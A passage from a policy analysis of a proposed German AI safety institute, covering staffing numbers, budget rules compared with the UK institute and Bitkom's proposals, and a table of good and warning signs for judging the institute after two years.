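| UK institute | Over €76 million | Over 250 (actual) |

With 25 people, Germany could test cyber capabilities and perhaps one other subject, and would rely on partners for everything else. With 140, it would have enough for a serious institute, with 25 testers on each of Bitkom's four subjects and 40 people for advice, security and foreign work. Bitkom based its later figure of €75 million on the British budget rather than a list of German tasks, so the government should ask what the extra 70 people would do.

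The pace of hiring will limit spending at first. Suppose the institute gets €50 million in its first full year and spends €15 million on 60 staff and €20 million on computing and premises. The remaining €15 million is 30% of its budget, the share that a rule like SPRIND's would let it keep. Under ordinary rules, it might have to spend the money hastily in December or lose it.

Bitkom wants the government to release funds only as the institute recruits excellent staff. This would prevent spending on an expensive laboratory that has no experts, but candidates for the top job will want to know that the money exists before they resign from a company. The government could guarantee five years of salaries from the start and release the money for computing as teams arrive.

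### A checklist for the first two years

Two years is a fair period for a first judgement. The UK institute was testing unreleased models within months, while Canada's took almost 20 months to publish its first blog post. Germany's institute would reach the two-year mark on 31 August 2028, but the questions suit any new institute. The thresholds are matters of judgement. Access to models and effects on decisions should count most, because an institute can have a good law, a full staff and a busy schedule and still achieve little.

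| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Are its tasks and legal form settled? | One public text sets out the tasks and their limits | The institute is still "virtual", or its remit has grown without new staff |
| Has it hired the right people? | A respected technical head; at least three-quarters of testing posts filled | Mostly officials on loan; long vacancies at the top |
| Does it see models before release? | Agreements with at least three leading developers, and a public list of tests | It tests only models that anyone can use |
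| Have its findings changed anything? | Several dated examples of a repair, a warning or a ministerial decision | Reports that nobody had to answer |
| Can regulators read its confidential files? | Written barriers, with agreed exceptions for serious threats | The same people test and enforce |
| Does it publish unwelcome results? | At least one report that a minister or a domestic company would have preferred not to see | Publication stops before elections or product launches |
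| Can outsiders see what it costs? | Its own budget line and yearly accounts | Its money is spread over other agencies' budgets |
| Do foreign institutes use its work? | Others repeat its tests or adopt its tools | It attends meetings but contributes no results |
| Are its own tests safe? | Live monitoring, outside review and prompt disclosure of incidents | No published rules for agents with internet access |
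| Could it survive a new minister? | Funding for several years and a deputy who can take over | Its programme depends on one politician's support |
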